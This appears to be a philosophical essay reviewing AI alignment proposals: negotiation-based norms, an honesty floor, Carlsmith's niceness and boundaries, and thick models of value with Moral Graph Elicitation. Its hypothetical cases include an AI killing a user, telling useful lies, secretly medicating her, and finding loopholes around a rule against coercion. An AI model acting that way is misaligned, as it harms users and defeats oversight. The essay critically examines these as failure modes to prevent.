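Negotiation favours whoever needs a deal least. Suppose Ana and a theatre company can share 10 if they agree and get nothing if they don't. The split that maximises the product of their gains gives them 5 each. If the company could make 6 without her, only what it gets above 6 counts as a gain, so the same rule gives it 8 and Ana 2. An infant or an unconscious patient cannot bargain at all, and very capable AI may one day leave most adults with little to offer.

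Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that a fair agreement has to start from a fair bargaining position, and may also require people to recognise one another as reasonable persons who are owed a justification. When collecting judgements about harm, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would often give priority to the people a system is most likely to hurt. These are good answers, but they give people standing before any bargaining begins. Ana gets a fair starting position because she is a person, so at least some of her protection cannot come from the agreement.

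People may also fail to agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this matters little when an AI hardly affects anyone except its user, since each person can run their own AI. For AIs with wider effects, they expect people to agree more easily on rules than on a ranking of every possible outcome.

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, object that even a unanimous agreement can be bad, because parties with bad values may write those values into the norms. People who regard bribery as normal might agree on an AI that helps them pay bribes. Kazeev and Phan would instead set a minimum standard that no negotiation could lower. Under it, an AI would aim to solve the user's actual problem competently, within limits set by accuracy, honesty and lawfulness.

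Their floor deals well with the temptation to tell useful lies. An AI that aims at good results for people will find that some lies help, such as exaggerating how well a treatment works so that a patient keeps taking it. Kazeev and Phan forbid such lies however much good they would do. The AI may choose what to emphasise and when to raise it, as an honest doctor does, but it may not make anything up. The floor would also have saved Ana's life, since murder is illegal. It offers her less protection against an AI that openly and lawfully makes her decisions for her.

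### Niceness and boundaries

In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith looks to ordinary ethics for protection. He thinks part of being nice is responding directly to what others want. If a man wakes up in an alien civilisation and is strong enough to kill everyone in it, their wish not to die is in itself a reason not to kill them, even if he doesn't share their goals or expect anything in return. A nice AI would likewise treat Ana's wish to live as a reason not to kill her.

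Other reasons could still outweigh this one, and an AI that only responded to everyone's wishes would be a preference utilitarian. Carlsmith rejects preference utilitarianism, partly because it gives weight to the wishes of sadists. He therefore adds boundaries, which divide the world into areas that different people control, such as their bodies, homes and property. A *meddling preference* is a preference about what someone else does within their own area.

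Carlsmith's main example is a group of people who love paperclips. They are kind and law-abiding, and they spend their own money filling their garages and backyards with boxes of them. Most of us would find this a waste, but in a liberal society it is their business, like a neighbour's stamp collection. He then supposes that the group grows richer and more powerful through honest work and fair trades, until it controls most of the future's resources. Everyone else keeps a secure and very generous share. He thinks that turning nearly everything within reach into paperclips would be a catastrophic waste, but very different from killing people and taking what they have. The rest of us could compete with the paperclip lovers for unclaimed galaxies, but their strange taste would not entitle us to attack them.

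Ana's worrying and revising fall within her boundary. A nice AI could prefer a calmer house and tell her so, but killing her to get one would violate about the most basic boundary there is. The same boundary protects Marta, who does not mind dying, even though her preferences alone would give an AI little reason to spare her.

Respecting a boundary can mean letting someone harm herself. Suppose Ana stops taking her heart tablets because they make her too drowsy to compose. Carlsmith observes that when we think it right to cross a boundary, we often do so to prevent another boundary violation inside it, such as child abuse. That reason does not apply to Ana, who is not violating anyone's boundaries. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would let an assistant put a person's values ahead of her immediate requests, which could help Ana but could also give the AI an excuse to overrule her. It seems better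 to separate what the AI may do to her from what it must do for her. It can argue with her, look for a drug that suits her better and refuse to help her mislead her doctor, but it may not secretly put the tablets in her food.

Carlsmith admits that drawing boundaries means taking sides on moral questions, and that he has no settled account of property, taxation or how much parents may control. He expects new disputes about digital minds, since owning a computer should not entitle anyone to torture a mind that runs on it. By that standard, the ponies whom CelestAI designs as victims have boundaries too, so what happens in a resident's shard of Equestria is not a private matter. Carlsmith also accepts that niceness alone does not guarantee a good future, because a world could respect law and property and still lose love, joy and even consciousness.

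### Whether an optimiser could be nice

Carlsmith describes what niceness consists of, not how to train an AI to have it, and he grants that Yudkowsky may be right that AI systems will not be nice by default. Training might still give an AI some liking for niceness, but the AI might then treat niceness as one more value to optimise. People who love dogs have bred them to be prettier and more obedient without giving the dogs a say. An AI that valued niceness in this way might likewise redesign those it was nice to. It could fill Ana's house with people who were delighted by every small kindness, and treat Ana, who finds help hard to accept, as an obstacle.

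One reply is that niceness should limit what the AI does rather than be something it tries to produce. This helps because a limit forbids mistreating Ana without giving the AI a reason to create more people to treat well. But Carlsmith notes Yudkowsky's prediction that an AI with such limits will look for the nearest plan the limits don't forbid, as CelestAI did with Hanna's rule against coercion. An AI forbidden to kill or threaten Ana might get its calm house by gradually discouraging her until she gave up composing.

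Most people would not want to take their friends apart and rebuild them, even if they had the power to. One possible explanation is that human beings learned how to care for one another over many generations in which people who received clumsy or overbearing care objected to it, and often had enough power to make their carers listen. This is speculative, but if it is right, an AI's kindness is more likely to remain recognisable as kindness when the people it cares for can make it change course. That is a reason to protect Ana's refusals separately rather than rely on a kind AI to respect them.

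### Richer models of value

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) returns to people's values but aims to describe them better. It starts with how institutions distort what people want. For example, someone wants close friendships, but an app measures this as engagement, the company that runs it counts daily users, and investors look at quarterly revenue. *Full-stack* alignment means aligning all of these levels, as well as the AI, with what people value.

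They argue that preferences cannot prevent the distortion, because a ranking does not show whether a choice came from a value, an addiction or social pressure. Written principles, such as those that developers publish for their assistants, can be too vague to guide a decision. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, an instruction to be helpful does not settle whether the assistant should supply them, refuse, or explain the ideas.

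Edelman and colleagues propose *thick models of value*, which restrict what can count as a value without dictating which values anyone should hold. In one version, a value is something a person attends to when making a meaningful choice. It must also be part of living well for her, not just a means to something else, so making music with friends might qualify but getting rich would not. Someone who asks for help with healthy living may turn out to care more about enjoying physical activity than about her test results.

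A model like this would have helped Ana, because it would probably have recorded that she cares about composing the opera as well as having it staged, and an AI cannot satisfy the first of those values by killing her. It might also have helped Nadia, whose assistant gave her a taste for scrolling. Edelman and colleagues discuss theories on which a new value improves on an old one if, from the person's own perspective, it corrects an error or omission. Nadia's new taste does not seem to correct anything. But people sometimes change without correcting an error, and an AI that allowed only improvements would be deciding for them how to grow.

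By itself, a thick model only describes someone's values, and it would describe an exact copy of Ana equally well. To that extent, the proposal is the inclusion reply with better information. But Edelman and colleagues also suggest that people should be able to inspect and contest an AI's model of their values. This would give Ana some standing, provided the AI had to act on her objection even when it still thought its model was right.

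Researchers have tested one part of the proposal, a method of finding out what a group values called Moral Graph Elicitation. A language model interviews people about a hard case, such as how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, and asks what they would attend to in choosing a reply. Some people who first wanted ChatGPT to quote the Bible against abortion turned out to care about whether the girl could consult a trusted and experienced mentor. Participants then judge whether someone becomes wiser by following one value instead of another in that situation. Their judgements form a graph that shows which values the group considers wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value was not judged the wisest.

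This is encouraging, but it shows only what participants thought of the procedure. The method does not include training an assistant on the graph, so it cannot show how such an assistant would behave. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few existing implementations.

They also hope that AI representatives could use such graphs to respond to new situations on citizens' behalf without polling them each time, because AI systems may act much faster than regulators can. The representatives would have to give reasons that people could audit. Edelman and colleagues leave open how the representatives could stay legitimate when acting too fast for human oversight in real time. As with Irene and her surgeon, correctly predicting that a town would accept a new power station is not the same as getting its agreement. The town's people need some way to halt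 the work while they decide.
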